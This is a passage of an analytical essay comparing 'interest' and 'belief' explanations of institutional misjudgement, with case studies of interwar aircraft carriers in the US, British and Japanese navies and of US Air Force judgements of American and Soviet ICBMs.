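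Vaughan explains why engineers accepted the damage for years, which a simple story about money does not. But she also traces NASA's habits partly to its competition for funds and its pressure to keep to a schedule. An organization's interests may therefore shape its beliefs slowly, long before anyone faces a particular decision. The gap between the engineers' odds and the managers' does not settle whether self-interest made the managers too confident. They had more at stake in the schedule but also less contact with the hardware, and either could have had that effect.

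### When enthusiasm is the mistake

In many well-known stories about innovation, including that of continuous-aim firing, the sceptics were wrong. A reader who knows only these stories will tend to see every sceptic as biased. The political scientist Kendrick Kuo argues in *Dangerous Changes* (2022) that innovation can also make an armed force worse. The danger is greatest when a service has growing commitments and shrinking resources. The service then bets on a new capability before there is good reason to trust it, and funds it by cutting older capabilities that are still needed.

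Kuo's main case is the British Army, which experimented boldly with tanks between the world wars. In North Africa during the Second World War, its armoured units often fought without enough infantry and artillery support, and German anti-tank guns destroyed many of their tanks. An officer who defended the older branches in the 1930s would have been protecting his own position, but he would also have been partly right.

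Doubts about a new weapon can be reasonable even if the weapon later succeeds, as the historian Christopher Gainor argues of the US Air Force's early caution about intercontinental missiles. Beliefs can produce enthusiasm as well as resistance, and Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald argue that they played a large part in which unmanned weapons the United States has bought. Self-interest could still play a role even if Kuo is right, because a service short of money has a strong incentive to believe in a cheap solution.

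### An interest for every conclusion

The logical objection to the interest view is that it can explain opposite claims. If an AI lab calls its model safe, a critic can say the lab wants customers and light regulation. If the lab calls the model dangerous, the critic can say it wants the model to seem powerful, or wants rules that smaller rivals cannot afford. Safety researchers may owe their jobs and status to the belief that AI is dangerous, but one could say much the same of people who study climate change or nuclear war.

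The fire case shows the same problem. The planners understated the damage from their own bombs, and a critic can say they did so because they wanted more bombs, but if they had overstated it, the critic could have said they wanted to show off their service's power. Rhodes similarly admits that he thought bureaucratic politics could be used to explain, after the fact, whatever the submarine data showed. Even if the critic has identified the real motive, an interested party may still be right.

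Predicting the direction of errors is part of the answer, but this is harder when an organization gains from errors in both directions. Suppose that for each point a lab adds to its estimate of a danger, it gains *g* because alarm attracts attention and loses *l* because alarm drives away customers. In the earlier model of a distorted report, *b* then equals *g* − *l*, and the report differs from the honest estimate by (*g* − *l*)/(2*k*). If the gain and loss are equal, there is no distortion in this model. An analyst who cannot say which is larger has no predicted direction to test. It may help to specify the audience and the occasion, since a lab probably loses more by alarming customers just before a product launch than by discussing the dangers of AI ten years from now.

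Comparison groups let researchers test a prediction when nobody knows the right answer. Kistiakowsky was an imperfect comparison for the Air Force's planners because he had neither their stake nor their years of working with blast.

An analyst can also check whether an assessment changes when the institution's stake in it changes, as it should if self-interest explains the errors. The fire research ended after the Cold War, when the United States was cutting its arsenal and had less use for an argument for more bombs. This timing seems to favour habit as the explanation. A defender of the interest view might reply that planners then needed arguments against further cuts, but this would count as a test only if the defender had predicted it beforehand.

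### Where the two views disagree

Both views allow for sincere mistakes, but they differ on the following points.

| Disputed point | Interest view | Belief view |
|---|---|---|
| How experts with the same training and evidence but no stake would judge | Differently from those with a stake | Much the same as those with a stake |
| What happens when the stake changes but the evidence does not | The assessment soon changes too | The assessment stays the same until people or methods change |
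| Which way errors lean over many cases | Towards what serves the organization | Towards what past experience suggests, even when this hurts the organization |
| What happens to welcome evidence that does not fit the usual methods | The organization accepts it readily | The organization tends to overlook it |
| Who would assess the technology better | People with nothing to gain or lose | People with different training, or the same people with better tests |

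## Aircraft carriers in three navies, 1919 to 1941

Only Britain, the United States and Japan put large aircraft carriers into service between the world wars. *Interwar Innovation in Three Navies* (Hone and Mandeles, 1987) describes two problems that all three navies faced in 1919. They had to fit new technology into their organizations and their ideas about war, and do so while budgets shrank and treaties limited their ships. Their early aircraft were broadly similar, but the navies organized naval flying very differently, so comparing them may show how much organization affects judgement.

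In December 1941, aircraft from six Japanese carriers disabled most of the US Pacific Fleet's battleships at Pearl Harbor. The attack made it easy to conclude that anyone who had preferred battleships had been biased. *Adopting the Aircraft Carrier* (Till, 1996) finds that policymakers in the British, American and Japanese navies had all underestimated air power at sea, the British most and the Japanese least. These rival navies could have made the same error because they shared a mistaken belief, or because the battleship officers who dominated all three shared an interest.

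### What an assessor could know in 1925 and in 1935

To sink a battleship, an aircraft had to lift a heavy enough weapon off a short deck, find a moving ship and hit it. Van Tol (1997), in *Military Innovation and Carrier Aviation*, points out that carrier aircraft of the 1920s could not carry bombs capable of sinking a battleship. Torpedoes could sink one, but to drop them pilots had to fly an almost suicidal approach towards the ship's guns. Few pilots could fly from a carrier at night or in heavy weather. One bomb on the flight deck could also put the carrier itself out of action.

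In 1925 the US Navy's only carrier was the *Langley*, a converted coal ship with a top speed of 14 knots. A reasonable officer could believe that aircraft would find the enemy and help battleships aim, but were years away from sinking battleships in the open sea. Another could just as reasonably expect aircraft to improve much faster than guns. The General Board, a group of senior officers who advised on what ships to build, had warned a few years earlier against changing a navy's practice on "mere theories" about untried weapons.

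Target practice did little to settle the matter. A 1928 U.S. Naval Institute article described one officer who was willing to let an anti-aircraft battery shoot at his plane all day, and another who was willing to stand on a battleship's deck while aircraft bombed it. The gunners had good scores, but they usually fired at a single target towed by a plane flying at reduced speed on a predictable course.

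The article favoured carriers, but its judgement was mixed. It correctly predicted that opposing fleets would first try to destroy each other's flight decks. It also called the Navy's two new 33,000-ton carriers, the *Lexington* and the *Saratoga*, an example of "how not to build aircraft carriers" and recommended much smaller ones. The Navy then built a small carrier, the *Ranger*, which proved unsatisfactory. It drew on its experience with the two big ships when it designed its main wartime class.

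By 1935 the two big carriers had taken part in several years of exercises, and an assessor could expect carriers to raid bases and knock one another out. Whether they would replace battleships was still an open question, because no aircraft had yet sunk a battleship that was under way and firing back. New ships took at least three years to build and served for ten to twenty, so a navy that guessed wrong could not quickly correct the mistake.

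### Billy Mitchell's bombing tests

Brigadier General William "Billy" Mitchell, deputy head of the US Army Air Service, thought that air power would eventually make navies obsolete. He wanted an independent air force on the British model, which would have taken over the Navy's aircraft. In November 1920 the Navy tested the effect of bombs on an old battleship, the *Indiana*. It set off explosive charges to simulate bombs and had aircraft drop dummy bombs to see how many would hit. Mitchell claimed the conditions were so artificial that they amounted to deceit. Horwood and Price (2021), who defend the Navy in *'A Fundamental Weapon'*, reply that the charges were heavier than any bomb a carrier aircraft could deliver, and that the hits from the dummy bombs impressed naval officers.

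Mitchell pressed for a public test with live bombs and got one in the summer of 1921. Army and Navy aircraft attacked several surrendered German warships, ending with the battleship *Ostfriesland*, which lay at anchor with nobody on board. Mitchell's planes dropped seven 2,000-pound bombs. None hit her directly, but their underwater explosions sank her.

The two sides drew different lessons partly because they had asked different questions. Mitchell wanted to show that aircraft could sink a battleship, and they did. The Navy wanted to know what each size of bomb did to a ship, and whether aircraft could find and hit one that was moving. The Navy could not inspect the damage because Mitchell had kept bombing past an agreed stopping point, and the *Ostfriesland* was 300 feet down. A joint Army and Navy board noted that, as far as it knew, no plane able to carry an effective bomb had ever flown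 from a carrier. The board kept the battleship as the Navy's main ship, but called the carrier "essential to the highest efficiency of the fleet".

Both readings suited the people who made them. Mitchell's supported the case for an independent air force, and the Navy's protected its battleships and its control of its own aircraft. But the Navy was right that sinking an empty, anchored ship with land-based bombers proved little about carriers.

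Admiral William Sims, the gunnery reformer, is harder to explain on the interest view. In February 1921, months before the *Ostfriesland* sank, he was president of the Naval War College and told a congressional committee that the carrier might become "a capital ship more powerful than the battleship". He said he would rather spend money on carriers and aircraft than on anything else the fleet needed. But he also opposed a separate air service, and that view matched the Navy's interest.

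### Moffett and the Bureau of Aeronautics

Mitchell's campaign gave the Navy a strong reason to develop its own aviation, which it might otherwise lose. Ivy (1997) says in *The Paradoxical Paradigm* that the Navy created its Bureau of Aeronautics in 1921 largely because of Mitchell. The Navy therefore had a stake in battleships, which could lead it to underrate aircraft, but it also wanted to keep its own aircraft, which could lead it to praise them.

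Rear Admiral William Moffett, a former battleship commander, headed the bureau from 1921 until his death in 1933. He had his own budget, so he could pay for better engines and for arresting gear, which stops planes as they land, without competing for the money every year. He also protected innovative officers and helped junior ones advance. According to Ivy, he pressed for at least seven large carriers after the *Ostfriesland* test.

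In 1925 a presidential inquiry, the Morrow Board, recommended that the Army and Navy keep separate air arms. Congress also required that aviators command carriers and naval air stations. A young officer could now take up flying and still hope for high rank, the kind of career path Rosen's theory emphasizes. Few senior officers could fly, so the Navy ran a course that qualified some of them as aviation observers.

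Moffett's opinions show how hard it is to separate the two views. Tsukamoto (2016), in *Japan's "Carrier Revolution" in the Interwar Period*, writes that Moffett came to see carriers as an independent force only after he took over the bureau. This fits the idea that officials' opinions depend on the posts they hold. But Tsukamoto thinks war games persuaded Moffett, and Ivy describes him as an enthusiast before his appointment.

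### War games and fleet exercises

When the congressional committee asked Sims whether other officers shared his opinion of carriers, he said the War College would "put it on the game board". Students there moved model ships across a floor, and umpires worked out the results from the known speed, armour and guns of real ships. The college could simulate a major battle without paying for fuel or ammunition.

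In a war game played in January 1925, an American fleet met a British one that was crossing the Atlantic to the Caribbean. The two sides had about the same number of aircraft, but the Americans had theirs on two large carriers and the British on six small ones. By the time the umpires stopped play at move 87, bombs had wrecked both American flight decks, while all six British carriers could still operate. As a result, only the British could use aircraft to direct gunfire at ships beyond the gunners' view.

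The staff criticized the American side for seeking a gun battle instead of attacking the enemy's supply ships. They also recommended several smaller carriers, the same advice that later turned out badly with the *Ranger*. The rules limited what the game could teach, because they reflected what the Navy believed about aircraft in 1925.

The games were most useful when the Navy could check their lessons at sea. Players had learned that it was important to strike first, and that a carrier's striking power depended on how many planes it could get into the air at once. Captain Joseph Reeves, who taught tactics at the college, took this idea to the *Langley* in 1925 and found ways to launch and land many more planes. The bureau supplied the college with aircraft data, and the college used results from the fleet's exercises to update the rules of the games.

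The annual exercises could involve hundreds of ships. In 1929 the *Saratoga* made a surprise mock attack on the Panama Canal, and in 1932 the *Lexington* did the same at Pearl Harbor. Jones (2026), in *Strategic Adaptation Under Fire*, notes that official reports focused on operational shortcomings and said little about the strategic implications. He attributes this to battleship-centred thinking and to real uncertainty. As late as 1939, Admiral Ernest King warned against using carriers for sustained attacks because they were vulnerable while launching and recovering planes. King was an aviator, so his caution probably did not come from a wish to protect battleship careers.

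American adoption was also gradual because aircraft first proved useful as an aid to guns. By the 1920s battleships could shoot farther than their crews could see, and a plane with a radio could report where the shells fell. The 1928 article assumed that of two fleets with comparable guns, the one with working spotter planes would win. A gunnery officer therefore had good reason to want aircraft, and carriers to service them, even if he cared only about guns.

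But aviation still competed with gunnery for money. The article put aviation at more than a seventh of the Navy's spending and warned that more aircraft would mean "fewer guns and fewer turret officers". If self-interest shaped their judgment, gunnery officers should therefore have rated spotter planes highly and bombers poorly. Many of them did, but a neutral observer who knew how little a plane could carry in 1925 would have done the same.

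### Britain loses its naval airmen

Britain led the world in carriers at the end of the First World War. In April 1918 it had merged its naval and army air services into the Royal Air Force, which took most of the Royal Navy's experienced flyers. For nearly twenty years afterwards, the air force controlled the aircraft on the Navy's carriers.

Van Tol thinks this did lasting damage. Ambitious young men who wanted to fly joined the air force, including some who might have become the British Moffett or Reeves. Promotion there depended on a belief in strategic bombing, and flying over the sea seldom led to the top. The air force also opposed larger carrier air groups, since every plane for the Navy meant one fewer for itself. The Navy had no equivalent of the American war games for testing alternatives, and its early carriers, which it could not afford to replace, held few planes.

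On this account, the self-interest that distorted British carrier policy was mainly the air force's. The air force justified its independence by arguing that bombers could win wars alone, so it had little incentive to find out what aircraft could do for a fleet. Its leaders may still have sincerely believed in bombing. In 1925, US naval officers circulated a lurid description of the "deplorable" state of British naval flying, but they were self-interested too, because they wanted to keep Congress from copying the British arrangement.

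*Fleet Air Arm myths, No. 4*, on the aviation blog Hush-Kit, defends the Admiralty, which ran the Royal Navy, by noting that the navy had six carriers in service in 1939, against five in the US Navy, and was building more. The Admiralty had also spent two decades trying to regain control of its aircraft, and succeeded in the late 1930s. These facts are hard to reconcile with contempt for aviation. But any organization might try to recover control it had lost, and six carriers with small air groups could be weaker than five with large ones. British officers seem to have valued aircraft highly for the narrow purpose of finding the enemy fleet, slowing it down and helping the battleships hit it.

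### Japan builds carriers without civilian control

Japanese politicians had almost no say in how the navy fought. Officers served as navy minister, and the parliament voted on the overall naval budget without controlling particular items. In 1916 a member asked whether the navy was spending enough on aircraft engines. The minister, Tomosaburo Kato, replied that even improved aircraft could not disable surface ships, so the battleship programme should not change. This answer suited a navy built around battleships, but it was also a fair description of aircraft in 1916.

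In Japan, support for carriers came from inside the navy. Eisuke Yamamoto, a torpedo officer, predicted in 1909 that aircraft would become "mid-air battleships". Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who later planned the attack on Pearl Harbor, championed aviation although he was not a pilot. The Washington Treaty of 1922 limited Japan to ten battleships, so its officers needed another way to offset American strength. In 1927 the navy set up a Naval Aviation Department, which controlled equipment and training. Officers tested ideas in war games at the staff college, and an experimental air group tried them with planes.

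This counts against the theory that armed forces need civilians to make them innovate. Tsukamoto concludes that Rosen's account of change from within fits Japan better. Rosen was on the committee that examined Tsukamoto's dissertation, so that conclusion is not fully independent support for his account.

Japan also gave its naval aviators only part of a career path. Surface officers with no flight training commanded its carriers. When the war began, about 90% of its naval aviators were noncommissioned, whereas more than 70% of American naval pilots were officers. The Japanese navy feared that many new officers would upset its hierarchy, and it wanted to keep promising its academy graduates the rank of captain. It therefore had superb pilots but few aviators with enough rank to influence policy, and too few instructors to train replacements after heavy losses later.

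Tsukamoto also compares Japanese aviators with Japanese submariners. The navy invested heavily in submarines but planned to use them against enemy warships in support of its battle fleet. In exercises in 1941, some submarine officers found that this role was impractical, yet their superiors kept to the plan. The submariners had no strong department of their own to press the point. Unlike the comparison between navies, this one holds the country and the enemy constant. But the aviators were also lucky that the attacks they had planned worked.

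### Career paths and cheap evidence

Historians long ago discarded the story that a "gun club" of battleship officers held back US naval aviation, according to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Learning War* (2018), and the evidence here gives it little support. Battleship officers certainly underrated carriers, but some of the carrier's best advocates had risen through surface ships, and an aviator like King could share the general caution. Self-interest better explains who controlled the aircraft and who got promoted, and those decisions affected what each navy could learn.

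| | United States | Britain | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of naval aircraft | Navy | Air force until the late 1930s | Navy |
| Careers for naval flyers | Open to high command | Better prospects in bombing | Few officers, and none needed to command a carrier |
| Cheap tests | War games, then exercises | No comparable games | War games, then a test air group |
| Pressure from civilians | Considerable | Limited | Almost none |

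The comparison somewhat favors easily obtained evidence over career paths as an explanation for how well navies judged carriers. The two navies that judged them better could both test ideas in games and then with real aircraft, and one of the two, Japan, did so without letting aviators rise very far. In the earlier model of a distorted report, such tests raise *k*, the penalty for departing from the evidence, because colleagues can check a claim. Career paths may matter more for sustaining an innovation than for judging it, since someone has to train the next pilots and argue for them when the budget is divided.

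Tests that needed few resources were not enough by themselves. Van Tol found no record that the War College used games in the 1930s to work out how several carriers should fight together, although Reeves commanded the whole US Fleet for part of that time. The Navy had to learn this during the war.

Three cases are too few to separate these causes. Britain's lag could be explained by its lack of war games, its navy's lack of control over its aircraft, its shortage of money or its older ships. None of the three navies had a good career path for flyers without also having a cheap way to test ideas. The comparison also leaves out Italy, which had no working carrier before the war, and France and Germany, which planned carriers they never finished. A better test of self-interest would compare battleship officers' written judgements of the 1929 and 1932 exercises with those of aviators who had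 read the same reports.

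## How the US Air Force judged its own missiles and the Soviet Union's

Each of the three navies judged mainly its own aircraft, so its officers' general faith in flying, or lack of it, could explain much of what they wrote. The US Air Force judged the intercontinental ballistic missile twice, first as a weapon it might build and later as one the Soviet Union might be building. This missile is a rocket that climbs above the atmosphere and drops a nuclear warhead on a target about 5,000 miles away. As with the imaginary air force run by pilots, the interest view predicts that bomber officers would underrate the American missile and overrate the Soviet one.

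### The American missile before 1954

*The United States Air Force and the Emergence of the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile* (Gainor, 2011) traces the American long-range missile programme back to 1946, when the Army's air arm hired the aircraft maker Convair to build a test rocket. The Army cancelled the contract in 1947, when money was short, and only three of the rockets ever flew. For the rest of the decade, the newly independent Air Force ranked long-range missiles well below anti-aircraft missiles and missiles that would help bombers.

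The Korean War brought more money, and in January 1951 the Air Force paid Convair to study a long-range missile, later named Atlas. According to the official history by Neufeld (1990), the missile had to carry an 8,000-pound atomic warhead 5,000 nautical miles, with half of all warheads landing within 1,500 feet of the target (the "circular error probable"). After Convair finished the study, the Air Force's research command wanted to press ahead, but the Air Staff in Washington kept the pace slow.

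In a September 1952 policy letter, the Air Force denied that missiles were revolutionary weapons or deserved special treatment. It classed the Atlas missile as an experimental bomber. Lieutenant General Earle Partridge, who headed the research command, protested that a weapon able to carry a hydrogen bomb more than 5,000 miles was plainly revolutionary. He predicted that "old fogies" would insist on sticking with aircraft.

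The letter looks like pilots defending their bombers, but it also helped the Air Force in a dispute with the Army over who should control missiles. The Army claimed that missiles launched from the ground were artillery and so belonged to the Army. The Air Force could counter that a missile was an aircraft without a pilot. Neufeld suggests that this rivalry may be why General Thomas White, then in charge of operations, left the letter unchanged, although he told Partridge that Partridge's points were good.

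The first hydrogen bomb, which the United States exploded in November 1952, weighed 82 tons and was too heavy for a missile. But in March 1953 the physicist Edward Teller and the mathematician John von Neumann told the Air Force's scientific advisers that a one-megaton bomb weighing less than a ton would be possible by 1960. It would be about seventy times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Bernard Schriever, a colonel in the audience, went to see von Neumann in Princeton to make sure he had understood. So did Trevor Gardner, a civilian who had just taken charge of research in the office of the Air Force secretary.

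That October, Gardner set up a committee under von Neumann to review the long-range missiles. It reported in February 1954 that the warhead might weigh only 1,500 pounds and could be allowed to miss by two or three nautical miles. It expected a working missile in six to eight years if the Air Force created a new organization to manage the project. Top Air Force commanders accepted Gardner's plan in March, partly because they feared losing the missile to the Army.

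The committee had interests of its own. Gardner had rejected the Air Staff's proposal to have the Air Force's existing advisory board do the review, and he chose members who he hoped would sway the sceptics. Two of them, Simon Ramo and Dean Wooldridge, had founded the company he hired to support the committee, and the Air Force later hired it to help manage the missile programme.

### Beard's charge and Gainor's reply

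In *Developing the ICBM* (1976), the historian Edmund Beard argued that institutional self-interest delayed the American ICBM. The United States could have had the missile "considerably earlier", he wrote, but the Air Force neglected it because its officers were attached to piloted aircraft. In his account, civilians who arrived with the Eisenhower administration in 1953 overcame the resistance. He called the objection that warheads were too heavy a "false issue", because lighter atomic bombs already seemed feasible in 1948. When the hydrogen bomb removed that objection, he wrote, the Air Staff fell back on others. Beard also drew on Morison's account of the officers who had resisted continuous-aim firing.

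Gainor replies that continuous-aim firing was ready to use when the Navy rejected it, but that there was no intercontinental missile to adopt. Early atomic bombs were heavy and relatively weak, so a missile to carry one would have had to be enormous and very accurate. Schriever later told Congress that a missile designed in 1951 would have weighed a million pounds and needed seven engines. Atlas, as built, had three engines and weighed about a quarter as much. Engineers also did not know how to keep a warhead from burning up as it re-entered the atmosphere. Pointed shapes melted in tests. In 1952 H. Julian Allen, a government engineer, worked out that a blunt shape would push much of the heat into the surrounding air.

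People with no flying careers to protect were cautious too. The industrialist K. T. Keller, whom President Truman appointed in 1950 to speed up missile work, concentrated on defences against Soviet bombers. In August 1952 a Defense Department committee unanimously asked for more study of Atlas. The Soviet Union, which had given its long-range missiles to artillery officers, also did not approve an intercontinental missile until 1954. But the Soviet case also weakens Gainor's argument, because Soviet designers did not know that a light hydrogen bomb was possible and went ahead with a rocket big enough to carry a heavy one.

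Self-interest may have had more effect on the accuracy requirement. The distance at which a bomb's blast can destroy a given building grows with the cube root of the bomb's power. By Gainor's figures, a one-megaton bomb was about fifty times as powerful as the warhead first planned for Atlas, so it could do the same damage from about 3.7 times as far away (the cube root of 50). That would relax the requirement from 1,500 feet to about 5,500 feet, or 0.9 of a nautical mile, close to the one mile that a scientific panel proposed in December 1952.

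The von Neumann committee allowed a missile to miss by two to three nautical miles, eight to twelve times the original figure and more than the bigger bomb alone would justify. The 1951 requirement may therefore have been too strict even for the bombs of its day. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, whose work Gainor discusses, suggested that a preference for bombers may explain why it was so strict. The committee may also have been thinking of cities as targets, since a missile can miss the centre of a city by a long way and still destroy much of it.

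Gainor concedes that the Air Staff stalled from September 1951, when the research command first tried to speed up Atlas. So self-interest might explain about two and a half years of delay. But the Air Staff also had a good reason for caution during that time, because even Convair did not expect a finished missile before 1962.

### LeMay and White after 1954

The von Neumann committee's report made technical doubts harder to defend, but General Curtis LeMay still had them. LeMay, who ran Strategic Air Command, the nuclear bomber force, from 1948 to 1957, argued that Atlas would become reliable only after "long and bitter experience in the field". He also ranked missiles last among his command's funding priorities, according to Lawrence Spinetta's *White vs. LeMay* (Air & Space Forces Association, 2013). If that ranking had prevailed, Atlas would never have gained the field experience it needed.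 Spinetta, a fighter pilot who had also held command in a drone unit, clearly sides with White.

White became the Air Force's second-ranking officer in 1953, and in May 1954 he made Atlas its top development priority. LeMay responded by getting his deputy, General Thomas Power, put in charge of the research command, which would normally have controlled the missile. White then had the Air Force create the Western Development Division, a separate organization on the West Coast with its own funds, under Schriever. The division was formally part of Power's command, but Power complained that he was responsible for a programme he could not control. In 1955 the Pentagon cut the number of authorities that reviewed the division's plans from forty-two to ten.

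LeMay vowed in 1954 that the missiles would "never be operational". When Schriever told him that Atlas could carry a one-megaton warhead, LeMay dismissed it as a firecracker. In 1955 he proposed cancelling as many missile programmes as necessary to pay for bombers, and in 1956 he told Congress that well-trained bomber crews would get through any defence.

In a more careful statement that Neufeld quotes, LeMay said he would consider an intercontinental missile "the ultimate weapon" if it could be launched instantly and was reliable, accurate and powerful enough. Atlas could not be launched instantly. Its crew had to pump in about 18,600 gallons of liquid oxygen shortly before firing, and a stray spark could cause an explosion. LeMay dropped his opposition after the Air Force began work in 1958 on Minuteman, whose solid fuel needed no such loading. Gainor takes this as a sign that LeMay's resistance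 came from more than attachment to bombers. But in July 1957 White, by then chief of staff, had made LeMay vice chief, which made him responsible for the whole Air Force and not just its bombers. The new job and the better missile came so close together that either could explain his change of mind.

White had less to lose, because he had spent much of his early career as a military attaché and had flown little. He later recalled telling his staff that the missile build-up was bad for "the traditional Air Force" but vital for the country. He also sent back a list of proposed brigadier generals because it contained too many bomber pilots.

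The resistance did not delay Atlas much after 1954. The missile first flew in June 1957, and the Air Force had three in place by September 1959. The von Neumann committee had predicted that this would take six to eight years, and it took less than six. Civilians made the main budget cuts. In 1956, for example, the Air Force secretary, Donald Quarles, made Schriever's division cut its budget request for the following year by about a fifth. Self-interest may explain what LeMay said about missiles and why White needed a separate organization to build them, but it explains little about when they arrived.

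### From a bomber gap to a missile gap

Meanwhile, the Air Force was estimating how many such missiles the Soviet Union would have. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* (Bird and Bird) reprints an internal CIA history of these estimates and a chapter by the journalist Fred Kaplan, who traces the estimates to an earlier mistake about bombers.

In 1956 US intelligence predicted that the Soviet Union could have 500 long-range bombers within four or five years. Air Force analysts had calculated the floor space of a Moscow aircraft plant and assumed that its output would rise as its workers gained experience and that a second plant would follow. The total matched the number of bombers they thought Moscow would need to attack the United States. CIA economists then noticed that the tail numbers on photographed bombers ended in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 or 30 to 34, but never 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. They concluded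 that the plant was building bombers in batches of five, not ten, as the Air Force had assumed, which cut the production estimate by about half. The Air Force replied that the sample was too small.

The Soviet Union settled the argument by testing an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launching Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, that October. In November the agencies predicted that the Soviet Union could have 500 such missiles by the end of 1962. In Kaplan's account, Air Force intelligence had essentially reused its earlier figure for bombers. But the CIA, which had no bombers or missiles of its own to justify, accepted the estimate too. Most analysts at both organizations believed that Moscow wanted a force able to destroy the United States, and the estimate followed from that belief.

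By the summer of 1958 the CIA had detected only six Soviet tests of intercontinental missiles. Thomas Lanphier, an executive at Convair with good Air Force contacts, had heard that there had been many more. He took the story to Senator Stuart Symington, a former Air Force secretary who was preparing to run for president. A committee under an Air Force colonel looked for the missing tests and found none. Lanphier still believed they had happened. In Convair's experience, a missile needed at least twenty tests before anyone could rely on it, so he reasoned that a country about to deploy a hundred must have carried out more than six. Over the following months, the CIA used much the same reasoning to conclude instead that, with so few tests, the forecast of missiles had to be wrong.

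The agencies disagreed openly by August 1960, when they issued National Intelligence Estimate 11-8-60. The Army and Navy estimated that the Soviet Union had a few missiles in mid-1960 and would have about 50 by mid-1961. The Air Force's figures were 35 and about 200, and the CIA's fell in between. Later analysis put the actual number of launchers at four on both dates. The table compares these estimates with a second set from June 1961.

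| Forecast | Air Force | CIA (1960) or majority (1961) | Army and Navy | Actual launchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For mid-1961, made in August 1960 | About 200 | Between the other two | About 50 | 4 |
| For mid-1961, made in June 1961 | At least 120 | 50–100 | "A few" | 4 |
| For mid-1963, made in August 1960 | 700 | 400 | 200 | 91 |
| For mid-1963, made in June 1961 | 550 | 150–300 | 100–200 | 91 |

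The order of the estimates is consistent with institutional self-interest. A large Soviet force justified more American bombers and missiles, while a small one left more money for the Army and Navy. Strategic Air Command, which had the most to gain, went further than the rest of the Air Force. Its intelligence officers gave briefings on Soviet missiles supposedly hidden in barn silos and medieval monasteries. As in the earlier model of a distorted report, the officers risked little by exaggerating because there was so little evidence to contradict them.

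But the Army and Navy also forecast too many Soviet missiles, against their own interest. In June 1961 the State Department, which bought no weapons, also gave higher figures than the majority. The CIA can serve as a rough neutral comparison. Its 1960 forecast for mid-1963 was too high by 309 launchers and the Air Force's by 609, so the CIA shared about half of the Air Force's error. The CIA was not entirely neutral, since its analysts were eager to break into military intelligence, which the armed services had largely kept to themselves, and correcting the Air Force was a good way to do so.

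The Navy's estimate may also have been closer to the truth because of its intelligence chief's prejudice. According to Kaplan, he had worked at the Oak Ridge nuclear laboratory during the war and could not believe that the Soviet Union could repeat what he and his colleagues had done. For years he refused to accept that it had exploded an atomic bomb. Such prejudice would produce a low estimate of Soviet missiles even if the Navy's budget had not been at stake.

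### What the satellites found

Analysts could not easily prove the missiles did not exist. They had found no operational launch site outside the test ranges, but spy planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union. The Air Force argued that the other analysts were missing the evidence. In May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2, which ended the flights.

That August the first fully successful Corona satellite brought back more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together. Better photographs in the summer of 1961 showed that suspected sites had no missiles or were still early in construction. Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel spying for the United States and Britain, had reported in the spring that Khrushchev's boasts were a bluff. The agencies did not accept this on his word alone, but it gave them a reason to take the lack of launch sites seriously.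 In September they lowered their estimate of current Soviet strength to between 10 and 25 launchers.

The agencies had made an understandable mistake. They saw the Soviet Union repeatedly test its first intercontinental missile, the SS-6, and assumed it would deploy the missile widely. But the SS-6 was huge, needed elaborate support facilities and used fuel that could not stay in the missile for long. The Soviet Union deployed it at only one operational location while it developed smaller successors. Air Force officers had reason to suspect the fuel problem because Atlas had a similar one, but the United States deployed Atlas anyway, and analysts could reasonably expect the Soviet Union to deploy the SS-6 too.

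Only the Air Force dissented from the September estimate. It argued that the Soviet Union would deploy the SS-6 until the new missiles were ready, and would then build those much faster and in larger numbers than the other agencies expected. The Air Force could still defend a high forecast because satellite photographs of empty sites could not show what Moscow would build next.

### The same evidence in London

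British intelligence had similar and perhaps identical raw information, but its estimates of Soviet intercontinental missiles between 1957 and 1961 were more accurate than the American ones. The evidence alone therefore does not explain the American figures. No British service was asking for a large force of intercontinental missiles, so the difference could support the view that institutional self-interest distorted the American estimates.

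But for most of the same period, British estimates of Soviet medium- and intermediate-range missiles were relatively poor. These were the missiles most likely to hit Britain, so the government had a strong reason to want an accurate count. The historical explanation for the mixed record is that analysts in the two countries started from different assumptions and both intelligence establishments were somewhat conservative.

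This explanation favours the belief view, though it does not show where the assumptions came from. American analysts assumed that Moscow wanted a force large enough to destroy US bomber bases, which suited the Air Force. An institution's interest can also bias people outside it who do not share that interest. CIA analysts made the same assumption without the same stake in it, perhaps because they had long relied on the Air Force for information about Soviet bombers.

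### One service, two errors

On September 30, 1957, White gathered his commanders and warned them against taking a "battleship attitude" to missiles. The same day, a special Air Force panel reported to him that by 1963 Soviet missiles might destroy so much of America's nuclear force that Moscow could start a war with little fear of retaliation. Many senior Air Force officers thus doubted the value of American missiles while the service's analysts thought Soviet missiles could be decisive.

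General optimism or pessimism about missiles would have moved both assessments in the same direction. The interest view predicts a low assessment of the Air Force's own missiles and a high one of the Soviet Union's. The belief view needs two separate beliefs to explain this, for example that such missiles were very hard to build and that Moscow would make any sacrifice to have them. The Air Force undermined the second belief in early 1960, when it accepted the other agencies' conclusion that the Soviet programme was "not a crash program".

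The two countries might also have needed missiles for different purposes. A country planning a surprise attack can choose its moment, fuel its missiles slowly and aim them at unprotected airfields, while one planning to retaliate needs missiles that are always ready. An officer could therefore reasonably think that Atlas was a poor weapon for the United States and that a similar missile was dangerous in Soviet hands. This would justify some of LeMay's doubts, but not a forecast of 700 Soviet launchers.

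A more serious objection is that different offices made the two judgements. The Air Staff and the bomber commanders judged Atlas, while intelligence officers counted Soviet missiles, so perhaps nobody held both opinions. Power came closest to holding both. In 1953 he wrote on LeMay's behalf that progress in manned flight should remain a priority "regardless of the missile program". Around 1960, as head of Strategic Air Command, he said publicly that the Soviet Union could destroy America's retaliatory forces. But missiles had improved a great deal in the roughly seven years between those statements.

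Kaplan offers a way to connect the offices, writing that Air Force intelligence officers were under constant pressure to make their estimates fit the service's budget. That pressure would have given them a reason to exaggerate, whatever they personally thought of missiles. But the service's interests were divided after 1954. Schriever's officers stood to gain from high estimates of both American and Soviet missiles, while LeMay's bomber crews stood to gain only from high estimates of Soviet ones. Anyone predicting the direction of the Air Force's bias therefore has to specify which office they mean.

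## Experiments on how a stake changes expert judgement

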